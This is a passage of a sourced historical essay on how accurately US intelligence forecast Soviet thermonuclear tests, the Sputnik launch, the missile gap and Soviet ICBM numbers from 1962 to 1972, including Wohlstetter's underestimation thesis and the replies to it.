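On 12 August 1953, eight weeks after the agencies published NIE-65, the Soviet Union tested the Sloika. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, roughly 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Four days earlier, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb.

The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955, dropping it from an aircraft over the Semipalatinsk test site. The bomb yielded 1.6 megatons. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, recounts how a man at a soda plant in Kazakhstan briefly lost his hearing, felt the ground shake and saw the top third of a fireball on the horizon.

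The lag and the verdict on NIE-65 both depend on what the two countries are supposed to have achieved.

| What counts as a match | First US test | First Soviet test | Lag | NIE-65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any device in which fusion adds to the explosion | Spring 1951 | August 1953 | Over 2 years | Allowed for it |
| A bomb of about half a megaton | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months | Probably within reach already |
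| A "full scale" device, counting the Sloika | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months | Over 10 months too slow |
| A two-stage device | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years | Not too slow |
| A two-stage bomb suited to an aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 | Almost 21 months | Not too slow |

If the Sloika was a full-scale device, it came more than ten months before the analysts' early limit. By coincidence, the first Soviet atomic bomb came before the CIA's earliest possible date by about the same margin.

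The CIA could have defended its forecast of this test better than it defended its forecast of the atomic bomb. The analysts had applied their limit only to a device based on Fuchs's disclosures, and the Sloika was a Soviet idea. They had allowed for independent tests by mid-1954, and this one took place in August 1953. They had also expected bombs of about this power. "Full scale" probably meant something like Mike, since the Atomic Energy Commission's *Progress Report* (1952) had called Mike "the first full-scale thermonuclear device" six months earlier.

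All of this is true, but the forecast deserves only limited credit for it. A statement that tests "might" occur by mid-1954 can hardly be wrong, whether or not a test takes place. An official who read in June that there was no evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and that a full-scale test within a year was very unlikely, would not have expected the August test. The analysts presumably had no such evidence, but the Soviet government had formally ordered the work more than three years earlier. The analysts' biggest failure was not knowing that this work was already under way.

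If only the two-stage bomb counts as a match, the forecast was correct, though this does not show that it was good. The analysts were right that the bomb would not come before mid-1954, since it came about 17 months after that. But they gave no most probable date, so a test in 1956 or 1960 would have fitted their forecast just as well.

The nine-month lag is also an imperfect comparison, because it runs from an American two-stage test to a Soviet single-stage one. In the Greenhouse series in the spring of 1951, the Americans had already tested a boosted bomb and another device that burned a small amount of fusion fuel. The lag from those tests to the Sloika is over two years. That comparison isn't perfect either, since the Sloika was much more ambitious than a simple boosted bomb. The closest American equivalent in power was King, a 500-kiloton fission-only bomb that the Americans tested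 in the same month as Mike. The Soviets matched its explosive power nine months later by a different method.

### How much the 1953 device mattered

In September 1953 Bethe and three other physicists studied radioactive debris from the Soviet test. They found a substantial fusion reaction but concluded that the device had only one stage. Bethe later called it "a big boosted fission weapon".

Officials disagreed about what this meant for American security. Time reported that Arthur Flemming, who oversaw defence mobilisation, said flatly that the Soviet Union could strike American targets with the most destructive weapon ever devised. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, doubted that the Soviets had a thermonuclear bomb they could drop.

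By February 1954 the analysts had raised their estimate of Soviet capability, judging in the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) that the Soviet Union could make boosted weapons of up to about a megaton. As an illustration, they calculated that its uranium would allow 12 such bombs at the end of 1953 and 80 by mid-1957, but they said they had no clear evidence of which weapons the Soviets would actually stockpile. A reader could easily have mistaken these figures for a forecast. The Soviet Union did not test anything as large as a megaton for another 21 months.

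York thought the Sloika hardly mattered. He described it as a step the Americans had skipped on their way to something better, and doubted that turning it into a weapon would have served much purpose. In his view, the Soviets did not match Mike until 1955. David Holloway's research note *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* endorsed York's finding that the device was not a "superbomb", the early name for a hydrogen bomb of unlimited size.

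Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, accept the physics but think that Americans have dismissed the device too quickly. They point out that Americans had political reasons to play it down. Teller's supporters blamed Oppenheimer for holding back the American programme, and a Soviet lead would have made that charge more convincing. Bethe took the other side, and York was arguing that the United States could safely have followed Oppenheimer's advice. This doesn't make Bethe's and York's technical findings wrong, but it may help explain why it became so important whether the device was a "true" hydrogen bomb.

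The share of energy that comes from fusion, a common test for a true hydrogen bomb, does not distinguish the Sloika from Mike. According to Wellerstein and Geist, it was about a fifth in both devices. The American weapon designer Carson Mark was happy to call the Soviet device a hydrogen bomb.

The Sloika was also much closer than Mike to being a weapon. It weighed about 4.5 tons and fitted into the casing of the first Soviet atomic bomb, which an aircraft could carry. Mike weighed some 80 tons, mostly because it needed equipment to keep its fuel extremely cold, and no aircraft could have dropped it. Mike released only about 1.5 times as much energy per ton of weight as the Sloika. The Americans did not test a two-stage design readily adaptable for aircraft until March 1954, so for about six months the Soviet Union was arguably ahead in usable thermonuclear bombs.

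The bombs differed less in the damage they could do to a single city than in their power. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield, so the Sloika, with 20 times the force of the Nagasaki bomb, would have destroyed about seven times the area. Mike was about 25 times as powerful as the Sloika and would have destroyed between eight and nine times the area that the Sloika would. The step from the Nagasaki bomb to the Sloika therefore multiplied the area destroyed by almost as much as the step from the Sloika to Mike. A planner worried about what one Soviet aircraft could do to Chicago had good reason to count the Sloika as a match.

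York has the better case on what the Soviets could build next. They first hoped to enlarge the Sloika to several megatons. By mid-1954 they could see that a version their aircraft could carry would be difficult to get beyond half a megaton or a megaton without a great deal of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen. They had a 1.8-megaton version ready by August 1955 but postponed its test until they had tried the two-stage bomb, which needed only about a quarter as much nuclear material. After the two-stage bomb worked, they dismantled the handful of large Sloikas they had built.

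### How the Soviets found the two-stage design

The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb only three years after the Americans, even though Bethe had thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets found the same design. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Americans revealed the design by testing Mike, their first two-stage device. The explosion put unusual heavy atoms into the air, and a skilled chemist could have inferred from them that the bomb had compressed its fusion fuel far more than ordinary explosives could. Bethe agreed when Hirsch and Mathews asked him whether three years was about how long the Soviets would have needed to study the debris and build a bomb.

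Other countries learned from debris in this way. Bethe's panel worked out much of the Sloika's design from its debris. He also said that British scientists had told him they got the two-stage idea by examining debris the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. But Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether the Soviets learned from Mike's debris, and a three-year gap would also fit independent work.

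Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the Soviet records they examined to suggest that Soviet scientists knew how the American bombs worked. Even after designing their own two-stage bomb, the Soviets were unsure whether the Americans used the same principle, so it is very unlikely that they had learned it from Mike's debris. They did have Fuchs's detailed accounts of American work up to 1946, but these seem to have been of little use for either the Sloika or the later bomb.

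Wellerstein and Geist think the Sloika led the Soviets to the answer. Its main weakness was that chemical explosives could not compress the fuel enough, so its designers had an obvious reason to try a fission bomb, the strongest explosive they had. In January 1954 the physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov sketched a box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other. If this reading is right, the Soviets did not need to repeat the American accidents, and Bethe was wrong to think a match would take a coincidence. Wellerstein and Geist admit that they are inferring something the Soviet histories do not state outright, but the sketch is better evidence than anyone has produced for the debris theory.

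The Soviets still got one large advantage from the American Mike test of November 1952, which showed them that a ten-megaton bomb was possible. York thought this knowledge was a powerful stimulus, and guessed that without Mike they would probably not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958. That is only his judgement, but the United States may have shortened its own lead by two or three years by showing that such a bomb worked.

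Once the Soviets had the idea for a two-stage bomb, they built and tested one nearly as quickly as the Americans had. Teller and Ulam wrote up their design in March 1951, and the Americans tested Mike about 20 months later. The Soviets took about 22 months from the January 1954 sketch to their own test, so almost all of their three-year lag came from thinking of the design later. As far as the records show, nobody in the Soviet laboratories had thought of a two-stage bomb when the CIA published NIE-65 in June 1953, so even a spy with full access to those laboratories could probably not have told the CIA when one would be ready.

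## The view that analysts judged timing well and then exaggerated: Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The CIA had been forecasting a Soviet satellite for almost two years, with roughly the right date, and had told President Dwight Eisenhower. Many Americans still took the launch for another intelligence failure, like the one over the Soviet atomic bomb, and an Ohio congressman accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". The agencies did much worse over the next four years at forecasting how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would field. The two records suggest that analysts can judge quite well when a rival will first have a technology, but then exaggerate how much of it the rival will deploy.

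### The satellite forecasts

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA's director, wrote that it was "almost certainly feasible" to launch a small satellite within three years. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reports that he judged the United States and the Soviet Union about equally capable of doing it. Sputnik went up three years and ten days after he wrote. Bissell was arguing that the United States should go first for the prestige, not predicting a Soviet launch.

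In a December 1955 NIE, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence thought it could happen in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets spared no cost or effort. By October 1956 the office was estimating early 1957 without that condition. In March 1957 the agencies wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957) that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year.

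These forecasts were much better than the atomic ones, since Sputnik arrived between the office's early guess and the agencies' cautious one.

But all of these estimates were about what the Soviets could do. The CIA admitted this in a 1958 review of past estimates: "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." That slightly understates the agencies' record, because in March 1957 they had also written that the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to be first. The United States was planning to launch in 1958, so a Soviet effort to be first had to succeed in 1957 or very soon after. Taken together, the two statements were close to a prediction.

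The CIA could not say in which month the Soviets would launch. In early April 1957 it had signs that they were preparing to launch something, but its analysts could not tell whether it was a missile or a satellite. On 10 April, Riabikov and Korolev (1957) reported to the Soviet leadership that the commission in charge of testing a new rocket, the R-7, was about to leave for the test site. The R-7 was the first Soviet ICBM and later carried Sputnik, so the signs fit both a missile and a satellite.

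In July a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. That month Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told the Pentagon that information on the timing was "very sketchy" and would not support an estimate of the probable date. On 30 September, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a report that the satellite was still being tested.

But Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, said in an interview years later that by May her unit had known the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. According to Page, the head of a committee on scientific intelligence refused to send this to policymakers because he did not believe anything the Soviets said in public. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave those dates, so Page may have dated this knowledge a couple of months too early.

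### Why Sputnik is an imperfect test

The Soviet Union was the first country to orbit a satellite, so the CIA's forecast was not about when a follower would catch up. The United States was the follower, and it launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik.

Much of that lag resulted from the Eisenhower administration's choice of rocket. In the autumn of 1955 it picked the Navy's Vanguard, which still needed two new stages and would not be ready before 1958, over a version of the Army's existing Redstone missile that could have been ready about a year earlier. Eisenhower preferred Vanguard partly because it could carry better instruments and would not interfere with work on military missiles. He also wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that any country could fly over any other in space, which would later protect American spy satellites.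 The order of the two launches is therefore weak evidence of which country was technically ahead.

The satellite was also easier to forecast than a weapon. The Soviets had announced in 1955 that they would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Their scientists discussed the plan at conferences, although one said in 1956 that they might miss the deadline. The Soviets needed only one successful launch, and they wanted the world to see it. Analysts who trusted Soviet public statements judged the timing well.

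### The CIA's defence of its record

Ryan and Keeley conclude that Sputnik was an intelligence success. They distinguish strategic warning that something is likely within a certain period from tactical warning of the exact day. The CIA gave strategic warning. Eisenhower's staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled in 2000 that the president had worried about a Soviet satellite for at least three years. The CIA had also warned that a Soviet launch would damage American prestige, and Eisenhower had decided not to race.

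The CIA has an interest in this conclusion. Ryan and Keeley's article appeared in the agency's own journal, timed to accompany the release of its Sputnik files. The CIA's web page for those files says that its scientists reported in June 1957 that a launch was "imminent". Ryan and Keeley's evidence is weaker than that. The title of the June article referred to preparations for an "early launching", but the text was hedged, and Dulles doubted the timing a week later.

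The main claim still holds, because it rests on documents dated before the launch rather than on officials' later memories. It is harder to tell how much the analysts knew and how much they guessed. Herbert Scoville, who ran the Office of Scientific Intelligence, told CIA trainees in 1961 that "we guessed right, but still did not succeed". He meant that the office had too few facts to persuade anyone to act. The CIA's own review of the March 1957 NIE also found that the estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

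### From the first missile to 500

The Soviet Union announced a successful flight of its R-7 ICBM in August 1957, and Sputnik convinced Americans that the rocket worked. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, so the forecasts that followed were not strictly catch-up forecasts either. American officials wanted to know how soon the Soviets would deploy a force of these missiles. Many came to expect a large Soviet lead in ICBMs around 1960, which became known as the "missile gap".

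In March 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence of a Soviet ICBM and expected the first operational unit in 1960 or 1961. After Sputnik they moved that date about two years earlier. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department later published, revised it again in August 1958. A committee of missile specialists reviewed the new date that November in *Status of the Soviet ICBM Development Program* (Heires, 1958).

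| Estimate | First 10 missiles | 100 missiles | 500 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Mid-1959 to mid-1960 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |
| November 1958 | 1959, probably the second half | Probably late 1960 | Late 1961 or 1962 |

Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a once-secret CIA history, give the Soviet launcher counts that analysts later established. The Soviet Union had no operational ICBM launchers at the start of 1960, four by mid-1960, and still four in mid-1961. It had 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963.

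Those figures are for launchers, while the early forecasts were for missiles. In December 1957 the analysts had imagined 500 missiles on 250 launchers, or two per launcher. At that ratio, four launchers amount to eight missiles, close to the "first ten". By that count, the agencies missed the date of the first small force by a year at most, and their March 1957 forecast was right. But the Soviets did not have launchers for 100 missiles until some time between mid-1962 and mid-1963, and in mid-1963 they were far short of 500.

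The analysts had a partial excuse, because they still described the numbers as arbitrary measures of what the Soviet Union could do. But in August 1958 they also wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force at the earliest practicable date. A reader could reasonably take the two statements together as a forecast.

By November 1958 the analysts had detected only five ICBM tests that year, though they had expected test flights to build up to three or four a month. The committee admitted that the agencies had "erred" in expecting so many. But it found no evidence that called for a substantive change to the estimate, except that the first ten missiles would probably come late in 1959.

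The CIA's member of the committee was even more mistaken, because he took the shortage of tests as a sign of deployment. He could think of no other reasonable explanation than that the Soviets were giving the missiles to troops for training, and he thought a few might already be usable in an emergency. The committee as a whole thought preparations for a 500-missile force would still be too small to detect. So neither the shortage of tests nor the lack of launch sites did much to lower the forecast.

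### How many missiles the Soviets would want

In August 1959 a panel of outside experts, most of them from the missile industry and the armed services, reviewed the Soviet missile tests again. They had expected 20 to 30 flights since their last meeting, but there had been 15. They concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the CIA therefore stopped calling it a crash effort. The panel still thought the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

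The agencies then changed their method and forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would actually have on launchers. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from February 1960 and also in the State Department's records, forecast 35 in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961 and 350 to 450 in mid-1963.

To get these numbers, analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites, and asked how much of that force Soviet leaders would think worth the money. According to Parkinson and Potter, the analysts set the low end of the range at the output of one missile factory and the high end at the output of two. They had no direct evidence of how large a force Soviet leaders had chosen.

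In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a closed hearing by demanding to know why the basis of the estimates had changed. Dulles replied that the CIA had more evidence than before. It did have more evidence about missile tests, but hardly any more about deployment.

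The new method lowered the forecasts, but the one for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high. Asking what Soviet leaders wanted was an improvement, but the analysts assumed those leaders wanted roughly what an American planner would have wanted in their place.

### The agencies' disagreement over missing evidence

Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a new search for launch sites. By April 1960 a working group from several agencies had checked about 95 suspected sites. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of construction on that scale. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph two of the suspected areas, which ended such flights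 over the Soviet Union.

The agencies disagreed about what this meant. That August, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from the same State Department records, gave three rival forecasts of 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the figures each side expected for mid-1961.

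| Launchers in mid-1961 | CIA | State Department | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of February 1960 | 140–200 | Towards 200 | About 140 | 185 |
| Forecast of August 1960 | 150 | Towards 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

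By June 1961, analysts had moved from forecasting to disagreeing, by a factor of ten or more, about how many Soviet launchers existed that month. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) sets out their reasons at length.

The Army and Navy thought that if the missiles existed, someone would have seen them. The R-7 weighed almost half a million pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and depended on railways. The Soviets had usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or while they built operational ones, and no such site had appeared there until 1960. The Army and Navy also took the failure of a long search to find even one probable base as evidence that there were few or none. The Army had already warned in August 1960 that the agencies would overestimate the force if they ignored such negative evidence.

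The Air Force thought Soviet secrecy explained the lack of evidence. It counted 10 to 15 operational complexes and was studying about 20 more areas. It wrote that if some of these turned out to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them", reasoning that would let it keep its view however many sites turned out to be empty.

The CIA took a position between them. It had "reasonably good evidence" for two to four complexes but estimated that there were 10 to 15, because it assumed it had missed most of them. It conceded that it could not be sure whether poor coverage or a small programme explained why it had found so few. In an annex, the CIA (1961) admitted that it relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles than for bombers.

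The State Department wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could have, which it put at 200 launchers. The request was fair, because a policymaker who reads only the probable range may not plan for anything worse. But even 50 launchers, the bottom of the CIA's range, was more than twelve times the real number. Parkinson and Potter are generous to their own agency when they call most of the June estimates, apart from the Air Force's, "reasonable".

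They also suspect the services of acting in their own interests. The Air Force ran the bombers and missiles that would answer a Soviet build-up, so it had a reason to fear one. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the Air Force had also favoured early dates for the Soviet atomic bomb in the 1940s, and those dates were closer to the truth, so an outsider cannot tell whether an agency is wrong just by knowing which way it leans. In 1961 the Army and Navy also had the better argument, because they had described what a large programme would look like and had not found one.

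### Satellite photographs and a spy

The first American spy satellite to return usable pictures flew in August 1960, and another photographed an ICBM site that December. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent. The CIA did not rely on him alone, and its June estimate still included 50 to 100 Soviet launchers.

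Photographs from June and July clearly showed two ICBM complexes and revealed that many of the suspected areas were empty. In September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported the agencies' "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers.

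The revised figure was still at least two and a half times too high, but the agencies could now forecast from a reliable starting point. They expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and there were 91.

### Why the estimates were so high

The R-7 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it burned very cold liquid fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long and it needed a large fixed site full of support equipment. The agencies concluded in September 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few R-7s and press on with a smaller missile. The smaller missile, the SS-7, could hold its fuel and needed far less equipment.

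American analysts had known for some time that the R-7 was clumsy. The 1959 panel estimated its weight at about 500,000 pounds but did not doubt that the Soviets would deploy it, because they were still testing it and showed no sign of having another ICBM. Parkinson and Potter defend this as the strongest evidence then available. But a country may keep testing a missile it does not plan to build in large numbers, especially if the missile also launches its satellites.

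The first hint of the new missile came in October 1960, when one exploded on its launch pad and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. Moscow radio said he had died in an air crash. American analysts knew that something odd had happened but took months to work out what it was.

Soviet leaders had apparently made their decision about the R-7 in 1958, so by 1960 a well-placed spy or a good photograph could reveal it, which was not true in 1953 of the date of the two-stage hydrogen bomb.

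Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to mislead the Americans. In February 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. In June of that year, CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper on Soviet missile claims. They had some reason to trust him. In December 1957 the CIA had observed that Soviet announcements of this kind were usually based on real performance, and the claims about the first ICBM test and the satellite had been true. Once Americans had learned to believe such statements, Khrushchev could get much of the political benefit of a missile force without paying for one.

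Analysts had also overestimated Soviet bombers before the missile gap. At an air display in 1955, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten bombers past the reviewing stand more than once. Observers counted at least 20, allowed for others out of service, and assumed a fleet of up to 40. This began a series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production known as the "bomber gap".

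The same estimates that greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the United States somewhat underestimated the number aimed at its allies. In February 1960 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 250 launchers in mid-1961 for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, and that the number would stop there. The photographs of 1961 showed about 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union alone, and the agencies put the total in service at 250 to 300. Since the Soviets were still building sites, the agencies raised their forecast to between 350 and 450 for 1962 or 1963, including launchers for a new missile with a longer range.

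## The view that underestimation was systematic: Soviet missile numbers, 1962–1972

In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American officials had forecast fewer missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union went on to field, and had done so for much longer than the missile gap, which lasted about three years. He thought many people had drawn the wrong lesson from the gap after 1961, when they took it as proof that American officials always exaggerate their rivals' strength.

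Wohlstetter wanted to refute a popular theory of the arms race, in which American planners expect too many Soviet weapons, build extra ones of their own to be safe, and so push Soviet leaders to build more too. He thought officials guessed too high at some times and too low at others, and that they "sometimes even get it right". But by his count, they guessed too low almost every time from 1962 to 1972.

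He also thought people remembered that officials had forecast too many ICBMs during the missile gap, but forgot that they had forecast too few of the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. He judged that the two errors for 1963 roughly cancelled out. Figures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the historian Raymond Garthoff, support him. In February 1960 the agencies expected the shorter-range force to stop at 250 launchers, but by March 1963 the Soviet Union had completed about 600, or 350 more. The agencies' ICBM forecast for mid-1963, also made in February 1960, was too high by about 260 to 360 launchers by Parkinson and Potter's count, so the two errors were of similar size.

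### Fifty-one forecasts

Wohlstetter went through the secretary of defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-range forecast of how many ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles, heavy bombers and medium bombers the Soviet Union would have. He left out missile forecasts that looked only a short time ahead and mostly counted launchers already under construction. He compared the remaining 51 forecasts with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972.

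Wohlstetter gave three reasons for using the secretary's statements instead of the NIEs. The secretary's forecasts were precise. They mattered more to the arms race because he used them to justify American weapons programmes. He had also assured people that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the NIEs, which, if true, made his forecasts less likely than the NIEs to show underestimation.

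| Forecasts of | Number | Low figure too high | Middle figure too high | High figure too high | Average middle figure, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 0 | 2 | 9 | |

Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, restates this result by counting how often the Soviet force exceeded the forecast range: it was above the middle 49 times and above the top 42 times.

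Wohlstetter thought even these figures made the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Suppose a rival has 500 launchers finished or under construction, an analyst forecasts 700 in five years, and the rival ends up with 1,100. The forecast is 64 percent of the true total, but the analyst already knew about the first 500 and foresaw only 200 of the 600 that came later. When Wohlstetter roughly corrected for this, he found that the middle forecasts had predicted only a third of the growth in ICBMs and about half of the growth in submarine missiles.

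The bomber errors had a different cause. Officials repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to retire its old bombers, but it kept them. The Soviet Union did not unexpectedly build a large new bomber fleet in these years.

### The 1962 forecast and McNamara's judgement

In February 1962, a few months after satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. Wohlstetter's figure for mid-1967 is 570, which is within the range and 70 above its midpoint. Garthoff's is "nearly 700", which is just above the range. An official statement quoted by Wohlstetter gives 340 launchers in October 1966 and 720 a year later, and steady growth between those dates would put the number in mid-1967 at about 625. The forecast was a little low but quite good for one made more than five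 years ahead. Wohlstetter counted only two ICBM forecasts whose top figure was high enough, and this must be one of them.

The forecasts then got worse. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, and the agencies responded by expecting the same growth to take longer. In October 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, not much more than McNamara had forecast for mid-1967.

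In April 1965, during this pause, McNamara told *U.S. News and World Report* that he saw no sign that Soviet leaders were trying to build a long-range nuclear force to match the American one. Many people who disagreed with him on most other issues thought the same.

Some of the new Soviet launchers were probably under construction when McNamara spoke. An ICBM launcher took about 18 months to build, and by October 1966 the Soviet Union had about 130 more than in 1965, so builders must have started most of them by the spring of 1965. McNamara could not have concluded from this alone that the Soviet Union meant to match the American force of about 1,000 ICBMs in silos. But the Soviet Union matched it four or five years later. Garthoff gives the Soviet Union 858 launchers in mid-1969 and 1,371 in mid-1970, so it probably passed 1,000 in the autumn of 1969.

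### Why the forecasts stayed low

Wohlstetter thought officials underestimated Soviet missile numbers partly because they had publicly overestimated them during the missile gap. He added that the earlier overestimate was itself a reaction to having been too slow in forecasting the first Soviet ICBM test.

He also blamed a theory, held by some American strategists, that a country needed only about 200 missiles, enough to destroy a few enemy cities. Officials who found this sensible assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Garthoff found this assumption in the October 1965 NIE, where analysts supposed that the Soviet Union wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and would stop there. A 1976 CIA review, which Garthoff reprints, adds that the analysts probably saw little military value in going far beyond equality with the United States, and so underestimated the political and military pressure inside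 the Soviet Union to keep building.

During the missile gap, analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to destroy American bomber bases. A few years later, they assumed that the same leaders would be content with a small deterrent. In both cases they had little evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, so they assumed those leaders would think as some Americans might.

Officials also misread pauses in construction, which could result from bad weather or preparations for a better missile. According to Wohlstetter, American and British newspapers reported between 1969 and 1972 that Soviet programmes were "leveling off" or "petering out".

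### Did Wohlstetter choose his evidence unfairly?

*Foreign Policy*, the magazine that published both articles, also printed replies. In the harshest, the arms-control specialists Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man, arguing that no serious analyst believed Americans "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces. The one quotation he gave to support the word had no source, and it was about which country set the pace of the arms race, not about estimates.

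They were probably right that Wohlstetter had made his opponents sound sillier than they were. The historian Michael Howard admired the articles but noticed "a distinct whiff of burning in the air" when Wohlstetter pursued an opponent (quoted in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta; Zarate and Sokolski 2009). His 51 forecasts still have to be judged on their own merits.

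Halperin and Stone also complained that the government had declassified the documents' forecasts of Soviet weapon numbers but not their sections on weapon quality. This was a fair concern in 1974, but Garthoff's later check of the NIEs partly resolves it, at least for ICBM numbers.

| NIE | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
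| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,100 by mid-1971 | About 1,450 |

The top figures in these forecasts were all too low. In 1964 even the Air Force, which had forecast the largest forces during the missile gap, expected no more than 900 missiles. But Garthoff finds that the NIEs of September 1961 and July 1962 were still somewhat too high, so the run of low forecasts began in 1963.

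### One build-up, counted many times

The 51 forecasts overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A single annual statement often gave forecasts for several years ahead, and the next year's statement covered most of the same years again. An official who in 1965 did not foresee the ICBM build-up would get 1968, 1969 and 1970 wrong. If the forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of being too low, the odds against 49 or more low ones would be over a trillion to one, but the overlap means this calculation overstates the evidence.

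Wohlstetter effectively had four cases, one for each type of weapon. If high and low errors were equally likely, all four would come out low one time in sixteen. Even those four are not independent, because the same officials were forecasting the decisions of the same government. The period also begins just after the missile gap overestimates were corrected, and it covers the whole of the largest Soviet build-up. Someone who scored only the forecasts of 1957 to 1961 would have found an almost equally one-sided record of overestimation.

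The overlap does not excuse the forecasters, though. They had better satellite photographs every year, and by the late 1960s they could see hundreds of launchers under construction. If they had learned properly from this evidence, their revised ICBM forecasts should sometimes have been too high. They raised the forecasts several times and were still too low, which suggests that they were holding on to an assumption about what the Soviet Union wanted.

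### Could the forecasters have known?

Wohlstetter conceded that a rival can change its plans after a forecast is made. Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, the month of the worst NIE in the table, and his successors expanded all the Soviet armed forces. The forecasts of 1963 and 1964 may have described Khrushchev's plans quite well. The 1976 CIA review accepts that Moscow may have been temporarily unsure what to do. This defence of the forecasts is much weaker for 1966 and later, when the new launchers were already appearing.

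American actions could also change Soviet plans. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled in his reply that in the early 1960s the agencies had expected the Soviet Union to build about 2,000 long-range interceptors for shooting down missiles, and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. It built fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze thought the forecast proved wrong partly because the United States acted on it. The United States prepared for large Soviet defences by putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviets then gave up on defences that so many warheads would have overwhelmed. He was relying on memory for the numbers, but Garthoff confirms that NIEs of the late 1960s mentioned up to 7,000 interceptors as a possibility. A 1972 treaty then limited such defences, so the forecast was never fully tested.

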